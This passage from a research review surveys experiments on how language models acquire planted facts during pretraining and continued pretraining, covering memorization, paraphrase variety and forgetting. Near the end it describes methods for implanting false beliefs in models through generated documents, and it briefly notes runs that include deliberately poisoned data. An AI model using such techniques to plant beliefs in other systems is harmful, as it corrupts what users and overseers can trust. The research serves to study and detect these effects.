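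The predictions also need an independent judge, because the same person made them, ran the tests and scored the results. Part 4.1 says that GDN "benefits least" from Canon layers, and calls the improvement over its built-in convolution marginal. For Mamba2, which also has a built-in convolution, it reports notable gains on two tasks. From this summary, a reader would expect GDN to come last, but the table in Part 4.2 puts Mamba2 last and counts the prediction as correct. The written summary doesn't support that order, though the detailed scores may.

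Readers can't use the two papers to check the prediction about the output gate, the component that scales what a linear model reads from its memory. Part 4.1 didn't report the prediction, and Part 4.2 doesn't report the runs that confirmed it.

It is also unclear whether every prediction came before its test. The claim that Canon layers improve transformers was public in May 2025, before Allen-Zhu released the large transformers in July. But he added the experiments on GDN to a later version of Part 4.1, and the current version mentions preliminary results from the larger runs.

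The weakness of linear models at retrieval was not much of a prediction either, since Allen-Zhu notes that Waleffe and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 model in 2024. He has, however, published the code and results for all 64 runs, along with the weights of the 16 transformers, so others can check much of the work.

Even if small experiments always ranked architectures correctly for larger models, that would be little evidence about whether their findings on extractability carry over. When Allen-Zhu compares architectures, both models train on the same text, so adding web text would affect both. The biography experiment compares training texts, so other text in the training data can change the result, as the celebrity biographies did. We should therefore expect a ranking of architectures to carry over more easily than a failure of extraction,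 because web text can supply the varied wordings that an artificial dataset lacks but can't add a missing layer to a model.

The ranking may not hold for frontier models. For transformers, the saving from Canon layers showed no clear trend across the three sizes. For GLA, it fell from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. If that decline continued, a GLA model with hundreds of billions of parameters would see little saving.

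### Similar layers in much larger models

Thinking Machines' Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and Marin 535B-A23B are open models far larger than Allen-Zhu's, and both now contain short convolutions similar to Canon layers. Both apply them inside attention and to the outputs of each block's attention and feed-forward parts, where Canon layers would act on the inputs. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives much the same reason for the convolutions as Allen-Zhu does, that handling nearby tokens separately frees the rest of the model from that work. Sebastian Raschka, who compared Inkling's architecture with those of other large models, lists short convolutions in every block among the details he has seen less often.

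This shows that developers consider such layers worth including at that scale. It doesn't show how much the layers help, because measuring that would require a second model of the same size without them. It also doesn't show that developers got the idea from the artificial tasks, since short convolutions appeared in language models years before Canon layers did.

### When to teach a skill

Allen-Zhu also concludes from the two-step failure that developers should include reasoning examples early in pretraining, because fine-tuning may come too late to add a missing skill. He cites an earlier experiment in the series, in which a model pretrained only on error-free solutions to math problems had not learned to correct mistakes. The model could learn to do so through fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining.

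Jain and colleagues' results with control models suggest that this depends on the skill. The model that saw no stories with twists in pretraining learned to write them within 3,000 steps, a tenth of its pretraining length. Learning to write twists was probably a smaller step for that model than going from writing error-free solutions to correcting mistakes.

Allen-Zhu's large runs don't test his advice, because none of them added two-step examples to the web text. A direct test would mix examples of an artificial skill into ordinary pretraining data and compare the result with teaching the skill afterwards. Bordt and Pawelczyk have shown that such mixing is feasible by including synthetic school mathematics in a web-text run.

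## Planting facts in realistic pretraining runs

In several training runs, including Bordt and Pawelczyk's, researchers plant facts, as in the small experiments, but surround them with ordinary web text. They still know when each planted fact appears, and the model also learns what models usually learn from web text. Researchers can therefore test whether wording, repetition and model size have the same effects when planted facts are a tiny share of the text.

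### Invented passages in OLMo

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the original pretraining of OLMo from saved versions that its developers had published. These versions had 1 or 7 billion parameters and had trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. During the resumed training, the researchers inserted 120 passages that GPT-4 had written on invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars.

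Each passage came with 15 test sentences in which the model had to predict a key phrase. Five copied a sentence from the passage, five reworded one, and five combined facts from several sentences. After every training step, Chang and colleagues measured the model's log probability for each key phrase. They tried three schedules: a single exposure, ten identical exposures 100 steps apart, and ten exposures with a new paraphrase each time.

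The probability of the phrase rose over the few steps after each exposure, then fell as training continued without the passage. The rise was largest for copied sentences, smaller for reworded ones, and smallest for those that combined facts. On this account, a model learns a fact by accumulating what remains of each rise when the next exposure comes.

To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues define the share of the gain that the model retains as

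R(t) = [ℓ(m + t) − ℓ(0)] / [ℓ(m) − ℓ(0)]

where ℓ(0) is the log probability before the first exposure, ℓ(m) is its peak after the last one, and ℓ(m + t) is its value t steps after the peak. The retained share fell roughly according to

R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

so the model lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. A larger value of a means faster forgetting.

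Paraphrases usually slowed forgetting compared with identical copies. For the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 with identical copies and 0.23 with paraphrases on reworded sentences, and 0.20 and 0.15 on sentences that combined facts. Across the three versions of this model and the three kinds of sentence, a was lower with paraphrases in seven of nine comparisons. But identical copies produced a larger rise at first, even on reworded sentences, and by step 2,000 the gains from the two schedules were similar.

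This benefit is much weaker than the one from varied wording and order in the biography experiment. However, the tests were easier, since each one gave the model most of a sentence about the subject and measured only the probability of a phrase. OLMo was also trained on each passage only ten times, too few to tie a fact to its exact wording as firmly as hundreds of repetitions might.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but a model that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had trained on 170 billion. If this holds at larger scales, frontier models learn more from a single mention of a fact because they are large, and longer training helps mainly by showing them more facts and repeating those facts more often.

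Chang and colleagues also infer a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still learn a fact. If the gap is longer, the model forgets everything it gained from one exposure before the next, and can't learn the fact however long training lasts. Training with batches a sixteenth of the usual size made the model forget faster and shortened the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, by a factor of dozens. In Gu and colleagues' theory, a fact's frequency is also decisive, but because a rare fact isn't worth the capacity it takes up.

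Whether there is a strict threshold depends on the shape of the forgetting curve. Chang and colleagues call the curve a power law, but the formula they fit is logarithmic and reaches zero after a finite number of steps. A true power law would never quite reach zero, so even widely spaced exposures could slowly add up. The practical difference may be small, because a model would still take impractically long to learn a fact if each exposure left almost no lasting effect.

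### Repetition and corpus size

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted texts in complete pretraining runs. They trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained only on web text, while the other also trained on inserted book passages, biographies, court records, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller sets of texts. Including repeats, the insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

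With the same number of insertions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized nearly every kind of text less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Gu and colleagues likewise found that a fact's share of the text matters more than its number of exposures. So an exposure count from a small experiment, such as the 1,000 exposures behind the figure of 2 bits per parameter, doesn't carry over to a much longer training run.

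Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training, not only on its share of the corpus. Wei and colleagues trained six more one-billion-parameter models and confined the insertions to one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, with the same share of the corpus, the model memorized more than one whose insertions were spread over the whole run. The order of the text affects real models, unlike Gu and colleagues' ideal learner, presumably because real models forget.

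Larger models needed fewer repetitions. One test checks whether a model has a lower loss on a biography that the researchers inserted than on one they left out. The table shows how often this was the case for the models trained on 500 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50%.

| Insertions | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| 16 | 69.6% | 89.7% |
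| 64 | 92.8% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

After 16 insertions, the larger model had memorized the text almost as well as the smaller one had after 64. Loss is a very sensitive measure of memorization and can fall long before a model can complete the text. For some Wikipedia passages, the loss showed memorization after 4 insertions, but a test that required the model to reproduce the text showed none until 16.

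### Biographies inside web text

Wei and colleagues came closest to repeating the biography experiment within a pretraining run on web text. They used a program to fill in a template with a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, occupation, email address and a long identification code. After a biography had been inserted into the training data 16 times, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always supplied the next item when prompted with the biography up to that point. It did much worse when prompted with only the name.

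When the prompt contained only the name and nationality, later items in the biography were generally harder to recall than earlier ones, except for email addresses and identification codes. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation of the extraction failure predicts this decline in recall.

Wei and colleagues also trained two models on biographies that GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased differently for each insertion. When the prompt included the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model chose the right item 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. But when the prompt gave only the name, training on paraphrases worked better if the biographies had been inserted many times. The prompts closely followed the wording of the original template, which should have favored the model trained on identical copies, so paraphrasing probably helped the model link the name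 to the facts.

The benefit of augmentation therefore also appears in web-trained models, at least at 8 billion parameters, but the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not produce any of the items from memory. These tests all asked the models to complete or choose statements, without any fine-tuning on questions, so they measure extractability less directly than the original experiment did. The models are public, so other researchers could run the original test on them.

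### A controller for exposure

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run, on subjects that included new facts, mathematics, leaked test questions and deliberately poisoned data. They compared their 1.5-billion-parameter model with a baseline that had the same initial parameters and trained on the same text in the same order, except for the 1.8% they had altered. The alterations did little damage. On benchmark questions not involved in any of the experiments, their model scored 55.2% and the baseline 55.5%.

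In the experiment on new facts, Bordt and Pawelczyk did not fix the number of exposures in advance. They took four of Chang and colleagues' passages and had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a control program measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers to four questions per passage. It compared this with a target that rose steadily during training:

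p(s) = 0.08 · s / S

where s is the current step and S is the total number of steps, 100,000. If the average was more than 5% below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases it would insert over the next 1,000 steps. If the average was more than 5% above the target, it halved the number. Because the doubling caused sudden spikes, the researchers later limited how much the number could change at once.

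By the end, the average probability was 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk count this as a success because the baseline assigned the correct answers very low probabilities. The success is modest, though, since 25% presumably means four correct answers out of 16, with four questions on each of four passages.

The run used 26 million tokens of paraphrases, or 6.5 million per passage. Even if each paraphrase was 1,000 tokens long, the model trained on about 6,500 paraphrases of each passage and still missed most of the questions. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model could complete a biography after 16 exposures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the Hubble model was larger and its test was easier. But the contrast fits the biography experiment, where completing a text was also much easier than answering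 questions about it.

The 26 million tokens are more than the minimum needed. The target started rising at the first step, so the program inserted paraphrases throughout training, and by the end the model had probably forgotten much of what it learned from the early ones. Wei and colleagues' timing results suggest that fewer paraphrases would have been enough if most had come near the end.

### Checking for interference

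Running ten experiments at once saves a lot of computation, but one experiment may change the result of another. For example, if the mathematics problems made the model better at answering questions in general, the experiment on new facts would overstate how much the model learned from the paraphrases.

To look for such effects beforehand, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a saved version of the baseline model and trained it for 100 steps, with the data from a single experiment making up about 1% of the text. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments and repeated the procedure with each of the others. The effect of experiment j on outcome i is

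Dᵢⱼ = Yᵢ(j) − Yᵢ(none)

where Yᵢ(j) is outcome i after training with experiment j's data, and Yᵢ(none) is the same outcome without any experiment's data. If the experiments are independent, D should be close to zero whenever i and j differ.

The test can detect interference. When the researchers applied it to ordinary benchmarks, they found that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on a harder set, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effects of their own experiments on one another, including in a version of the model from later in training and in OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

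A test of 100 steps may miss effects that build up slowly, such as competition for capacity over a whole training run. It also doesn't work for experiments that remove text. One of the ten experiments deleted certain passages from the training data to see whether the model could still complete them, but the saved version had already trained on those passages. Wei and colleagues checked for interference more directly by pretraining three models, each with only one category of insertions. On the tests for its category, each behaved like the model trained with all the insertions. This is better evidence, but the method requires a full training run for each category, and the results cover only models with a billion parameters.

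### Longer mathematics problems

The mathematics experiment tested a result from small models in a pretraining run on web text. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues trained GPT-2 models only on invented school math problems and found that the models could solve problems with more steps than any in their training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk added 500,000 such problems, each needing at most ten steps, to their run. These problems made up about 0.09% of the text.

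The problems describe quantities that depend on one another. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so a random guess is right 4.3% of the time. The models wrote out their solutions. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved after seeing three worked examples.

| Steps needed | With the problems in training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
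| 8 | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

The model outperformed the baseline on 11- and 12-step problems, although it had never trained on problems that long. With about 8,000 test problems at each length, chance can't easily explain the difference. In one case, the model solved an 11-step problem with no unnecessary steps, as Ye and colleagues' models had learned to do.

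The direction of the earlier result therefore held in a model that spent more than 99.9% of its training on other text, but the specialized models solved far more problems. The model had also barely learned the ten-step problems, so its scores at 11 and 12 steps look like a continuation of a steady decline and are weak evidence that it learned a general method.

The results also depended on model size. After training on the same data, a model with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the easiest problems, while one with 546 million learned some of them. OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters already solved about 80% of one-step problems before the researchers added any. An artificial task can therefore fail to show an effect because it is too hard for a small model or too easy for a large one.

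### Whether invented facts behave like real ones

All of these experiments, apart from the insertions of real text, assume that a model learns invented facts in much the same way as real ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, doubted this enough to avoid invented facts altogether. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts makes it less accurate about familiar ones. (It did, if fine-tuning lasted long enough for the model to learn the new facts.)

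They rejected two ways of inventing a fact. The first was to invent both the subject and the answer, as in the biography experiment, but most new facts a model comes across are about subjects it already knows something about. The second was to give a real subject a false answer, for example that Barack Obama was born in London. A model that already knows he was born in Honolulu would then have to replace a fact, which may be quite different from learning a new one.

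Gekhman and colleagues instead sorted real facts by whether Google's PaLM 2-S had already learned them. They asked the model about each fact using ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they counted the fact as unknown. They estimate that the model had in fact learned at most 3% of the facts in this group.

This solves the problem of unfamiliar subjects, but it gives up the main reason for planting facts, which is to control how often a fact appears in pretraining and in what wording. The method also tests only whether the model can give the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models store many facts they can't recall when asked, so some of the "unknown" facts may already have been stored. Learning one of those could be easier than learning a new one.

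Another option is to plant new facts that are about real subjects but don't contradict anything the model has already learned. Balesni and colleagues did something close to this by linking an invented person to a real programming language. Their models could then answer questions that they failed when everything was invented. This difference is some of the best evidence that Gekhman and colleagues' worry is justified, at least for questions that combine facts.

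### Learning the style of a fictional corpus

Invented text can also mislead researchers, because a model may guess the answers from general patterns it has learned in the text. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more realistic collection than Chang and colleagues' passages, which they criticize for relying on futuristic subjects such as interstellar travel. GPT-4o invented 100 events and described each in news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the events.

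The researchers then continued pretraining Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% web text. In one experiment, they left out all documents covering one third of the events. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events left out of the training text | 30.5% | 43.4% |

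The model improved by 13.4 percentage points on the events it had trained on and by 12.9 points on events it had never encountered. The half-point difference is well within what chance could produce with about 3,000 questions. Without the held-out events, the whole gain would have looked like newly learned facts.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues ruled out other explanations for the gain. A model trained only on the web text did not improve, so the fiction caused the gain. They used only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the source document, so general knowledge was probably not enough to answer them. The models trained on the fiction also got no better at predicting the answers to real trivia questions, so they had not simply become better at answering questions in general.

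The multiple-choice options explain part of the gain. About a third of the questions included the odd option "Western and Eastern", which the model often chose at first and later stopped choosing. Without the questions where this happened, the model still made about 21% of the possible improvement on questions about trained events and 19% on questions about the others. The researchers couldn't trace the remaining gain to shared names or words. It may arise because the documents resemble one another, since a single model wrote them all from similar instructions.

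In any experiment that plants text written by a language model, some of the improvement may come from the model getting used to the text's style. Chang and colleagues measured how much the probability of a phrase rose from its earlier value, and some of that rise might come from getting used to science fiction about Mars. Style can't easily explain why copied sentences gained more than reworded ones, but it could contribute to the gains on all of them. Experimenters can correct for this by asking the same kinds of questions about invented texts the model never trained on, then subtracting the improvement on those from the improvement on the planted texts.

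Wei and colleagues included this control by leaving some biographies out of the training data. Their models assigned higher probabilities to these unseen biographies than models trained only on web text did, so they had learned the biographies' style. Because the researchers chose at random how many times to insert each biography, the difference between biographies inserted 16 times and those never inserted still measures what the models learned about individual people.

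The held-out texts must be separate from the training data, however. In one of Wei and colleagues' test sets, many items began with the same sentence, and some of these ended up in the training data while others were held out. Models trained with the insertions scored above 50% on the held-out items, compared with almost zero for models trained without them, and the researchers dropped the set from their analysis of repetition.

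The original biography experiment has less of this problem than the newer, more realistic ones. Because Allen-Zhu and Li drew the attributes at random, learning the style of the biographies barely helps a model guess Anya's birth city. Wei and colleagues made their biographies more plausible by matching names, birthplaces and universities to nationalities, and even models trained only on web text could often guess a nationality from a name. Realistic details make planted facts more like real ones but also give the model more ways to guess them.

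Real texts that are new to the model can check both worries. Wei and colleagues inserted court records about real people and Wikipedia passages written after the cutoff of their web data. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens completed personal details in the court records almost perfectly after 16 insertions, the same number as for the invented biographies. This suggests that whether a text is invented makes little difference to how well a model memorizes it. The researchers tested the court records only by giving the model the preceding text, so the comparison doesn't show whether invented facts are also as easy to extract as real ones.

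## Continued pretraining of larger models on planted documents

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a large model from scratch with planted facts, so those testing larger models usually continue pretraining an existing one, as Jiang and colleagues did when they trained Llama-2 on articles about new films. Researchers who do this know exactly what they added, but not what the model had already learned. A pretrained model also has skills that the biography models lacked, and experiments with small models suggest how much these skills matter.

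### What small models predict

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person appeared about 32 times, with a new combination of wordings in a new order each time. The researchers held back some wordings for each person and tested the model on those, so it couldn't succeed just by memorizing sentences.

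The model learned in three stages. It first learned which answers were possible, for example that a birthplace is one of 800 cities. Its accuracy then stayed near zero for a long time, and this plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn who was born where only after the plateau.

During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Until it did, most of the training signal from a wrongly predicted birthplace went to irrelevant words instead of the name. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with its attention patterns replaced by those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

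The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The researchers gave person number i a probability of appearing of

P(i) ∝ i^(−α)

so everyone appears equally often if α is 0, and the first person appears 1,000 times as often as the thousandth if α is 1. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. Frequent people help the model learn how to recall facts, but the rare ones then take longer to learn.

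Training can avoid this trade-off by starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way reached 94.92% accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people throughout would have scored 63.26% on the full 128,000, counting the people it never saw as wrong. The early repetition therefore helped the model learn about everyone. Zucchet and colleagues think this partly explains why including celebrities helped in the original biography experiment.

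Teaching the model about new people after training worked much less well. When the researchers trained the finished model only on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within about a hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the eventual loss of accuracy but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably in the layers that store the facts. Further training on rare people from the original data didn't cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70%.

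These results suggest that a web-trained model should learn new facts faster than a model trained from scratch, because it has already learned to recall facts about a name. They also suggest that it will forget old facts unless some of its old training text is mixed in with the new. The forgetting is probably milder in practice. Zucchet and colleagues' model forgot more than the partly trained OLMo models into which Chang and colleagues inserted passages, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to a more abrupt change in their model's training text.

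### Expanding 265 documents into 455 million tokens

*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the closest tests of varied presentation in a larger model. The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, including science fiction and journalism, totaling 1.3 million tokens. The documents came with 4,609 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers added each document's title and author to its questions so that the questions made sense without the text.

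The EntiGraph method has GPT-4 list the important people, things and concepts in a document, then explain how two or three of them are related in that document. For an article about American dentistry, one such pair is fluoride and tooth enamel. A list of 30 items contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so GPT-4 can write a lot of text about even a short article. The method produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text as the original documents.

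Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, the only size they tested, on this text twice, with web text making up 10% of the mixture. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents instead lowered it to 38.2%. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of EntiGraph tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

The model trained on the original documents is a poor control for exposure because it made only four passes through them, so it trained on far fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues chose four passes because this worked best on a validation set, so more repetition apparently didn't help, but the comparison still changes both variety and exposure. The paraphrase baseline is a better control. GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote the documents at three levels of difficulty, and these paraphrases helped less than the same number of tokens from EntiGraph.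 The researchers stopped paraphrasing at 38 million tokens because accuracy was growing more slowly, so the experiment doesn't show what 455 million tokens of paraphrases would have done.

Only 3.0% of the four-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the originals, compared with 3.7% for EntiGraph. EntiGraph's advantage must therefore come from something other than new wording, most likely from putting different facts next to each other. In the biography experiment, too, new sentence orders helped more than new wordings.

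GPT-4 might also have added its own knowledge to the text it generated. To check, Yang and colleagues generated 334 million tokens with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model they were training. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text but grew at the same rate. It also exceeded the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without the documents. Copying from a stronger model therefore can't explain most of the gain.

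### Facts that the original only implies

Yang and colleagues explain the growth in accuracy with a simple mathematical model that raises a different problem. They treat the documents as a network of V entities in which any two have a direct link with probability p. A language model trained on the documents memorizes these links and nothing else. Each new piece of synthetic text picks two entities at random, finds a path between them if there is one, and states the direct links from the first entity to every other entity on the path. After t pieces of text, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

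Acc(t) ≈ p + C · [1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ]

where C depends on how many pairs of entities have a path between them, aₖ is the chance that one piece of text links a pair of type k, and μ(k) is the proportion of pairs of that type. Some pairs lie on many paths and get linked early, while others take much longer. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of t, and finally levels off. The formula fits the measured accuracy well, though a sum of exponentials can fit many smooth curves.

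In this account, the synthetic text states links that the originals only imply. If a story says a pilot works for a company and the company owns a ship, EntiGraph may produce a passage about the pilot and the ship. The model then doesn't have to combine the two facts itself. The two-step experiments showed that models with about 8 billion parameters do this poorly. Some of the gain may therefore come from inferences the generator already made, rather than from easier access to facts in the original text.

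The model could have picked the right option without being able to produce the answer from memory, because each question had four options and the model saw five worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering. The original Llama model, with no extra training, already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

A further test came closer to measuring extractability. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general conversations, then asked them to summarize the articles from only the title and author. When asked for longer summaries, the EntiGraph model included more of the important points and only a few more false claims, while the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims. Because the fine-tuning only taught the models to follow instructions, the EntiGraph model must have learned the articles' contents during continued pretraining, apart from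 anything it already knew about them.

### Letting the model choose how to study

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of varied training text, using short questions without answer options. In this method, a model suggests ways to study a document, such as putting historical events on a timeline, and then writes new text using each suggestion. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text for its own training, so it couldn't learn from a more knowledgeable model.

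The table shows its scores on 3,449 questions about obscure facts in Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial reports. Each trained version had up to 20,000 steps of training on a mixture that was 10% web text.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
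| Questions with answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, no particular test in mind | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

Repetition was much less effective than varied text for the same number of training steps. Paraphrases helped less than other kinds of new text, and when Lin and colleagues generated up to 3.5 billion words of them, the benefit leveled off early. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases therefore probably would not have caught up, even with more tokens.

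Lin and colleagues checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions and found that the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of them than the Active Reading text did, so coverage doesn't seem to explain Active Reading's advantage. The Active Reading texts were less similar to one another, which fits the idea that variety helped, but the researchers didn't vary similarity on its own.

The main weakness of the Wikipedia test is that the facts weren't new to Llama. The researchers chose Wikipedia partly because every major model has trained on it several times. Llama may already have stored many of these facts too weakly to recall them, and the extra training may have strengthened them rather than taught new ones. The results are good evidence about which training text makes obscure facts easier to recall, but weaker evidence about how a model learns facts it has never encountered.

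Lin and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter model, their largest, but its scores are hard to use. They report that it answered 75.8% of the Wikipedia questions correctly before any extra training. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1% on the larger question set. Most of the Wikipedia questions are probably about as difficult as those in the larger set, so the 75.8% figure looks like an error.

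### Web text and the learning rate

The smaller model did much worse when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles to its training text. They fixed this by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in more web text. In a series of runs, they kept the number of steps on the target articles at 5,000 and reduced these articles' share of the training text from 80% to 2.5% by adding equal amounts of web text and Active Reading text about other articles. Accuracy on the target articles was poor in some high-share runs but recovered as the share fell.

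This is surprising, because Gu and colleagues found that models learn facts less well when those facts make up a smaller share of the text. Lin and colleagues leave the cause open. The high learning rate may have damaged the model's existing abilities, and longer training may have repaired them. The other articles may also have helped, as celebrities did in the biography experiment. Web text clearly did more than dilute the facts, but the runs changed the amounts of web text and text about other articles along with the length of training, so they can't separate these explanations.

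For their final model, Lin and colleagues applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia and continued training Llama 3.1 8B for 8 trillion tokens, half of them from ordinary pretraining data. Its score on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than the 405-billion-parameter Llama's score. The pretraining data didn't prevent all forgetting, and accuracy fell from 54.4% to 48.6% on school math problems and from 48.0% to 39.4% on short programming tasks.

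### Planting false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model

Researchers can avoid the problem of prior knowledge by planting false claims. If a model says that cakes bake at 450°F, it probably didn't learn this in its original pretraining, where the usual figure was 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, mostly in separate copies of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 web pages.

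The researchers then asked the model direct questions and gave it tasks in which the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. For most claims, its responses in both cases were consistent with the false version, and they usually stayed that way when it was given another model's arguments against the claim. Its responses were less stable for claims that contradicted basic science.

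Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to produce the documents, while keeping the number of documents at 40,000. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. More variety made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks.

This result does not necessarily contradict the biography experiment, because even the least varied training text here contained thousands of paraphrases rather than a single wording. A model may need only a few wordings to recall a fact directly, but many kinds of document to use it more widely. Lee and colleagues' finding that blog posts and textbook passages helped more than paraphrases is consistent with this explanation.

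The experiment also gives some evidence about whether models store planted claims in the same way as ordinary facts. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. They included true claims because otherwise a probe might only have detected that a claim came from generated documents. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Planted claims that don't conflict with much else may therefore look like ordinary knowledge inside the model, at least to a linear probe.

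Models trained only on the generated documents did, however, bring up the planted claim in answers to loosely related questions. Adding web pages to the training data reduced this, and starting each document with a special marker that the model didn't have to predict reduced it further.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) worked with models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-8B. They trained each copy of the model on documents about a single false fact. As a side effect, the copies became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed.

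Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by the fact it was about. They then put a new false fact in the prompt. The original model answered as if the fact were its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 other facts. Training on planted documents can therefore make a model more willing to accept claims in general, which could raise its score on a planted claim even if it recalls that claim no better. The test doesn't measure whether the model stored the new fact, because the fact was in the prompt.

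### What survives for ordinary pretraining

In all these experiments, unlike in the biography experiment, the model can already answer questions and recall facts when it first trains on the new documents. Frontier models also see most of their training text after learning these skills, so in this respect continued pretraining resembles most of a frontier run better than training from scratch on biographies does. If the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment has a counterpart in web pretraining, it probably ends early in a run of trillions of tokens. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining didn't help OLMo gain more from each exposure.

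The learning rate is more of a concern. Yang and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.000005, one sixtieth of the rate that Lin and colleagues eventually needed for a large set of articles. A low rate protects old knowledge but may change the model too little to store many new facts. Results from a few hundred documents at a low rate are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the same documents among millions of others.

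Facts planted late in training also have an advantage over ordinary facts, because researchers usually test the model right after it has trained on the new documents, before it has had much time to forget them. A model that learns a fact in the middle of pretraining can forget it during the rest of the run, and Wei and colleagues' timing results show how much difference that can make.

These problems probably don't change the direction of the main result, which is that models learn more from varied documents than from repeated ones. Two models that start from the same parameters and follow the same schedule have the same skills, prior knowledge and late exposure, so these can't by themselves explain why one does better. Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both found an advantage for varied documents, and Lin and colleagues also matched the number of training steps. It is reasonable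 to expect the same direction in ordinary pretraining, though the size of the effect could be very different.

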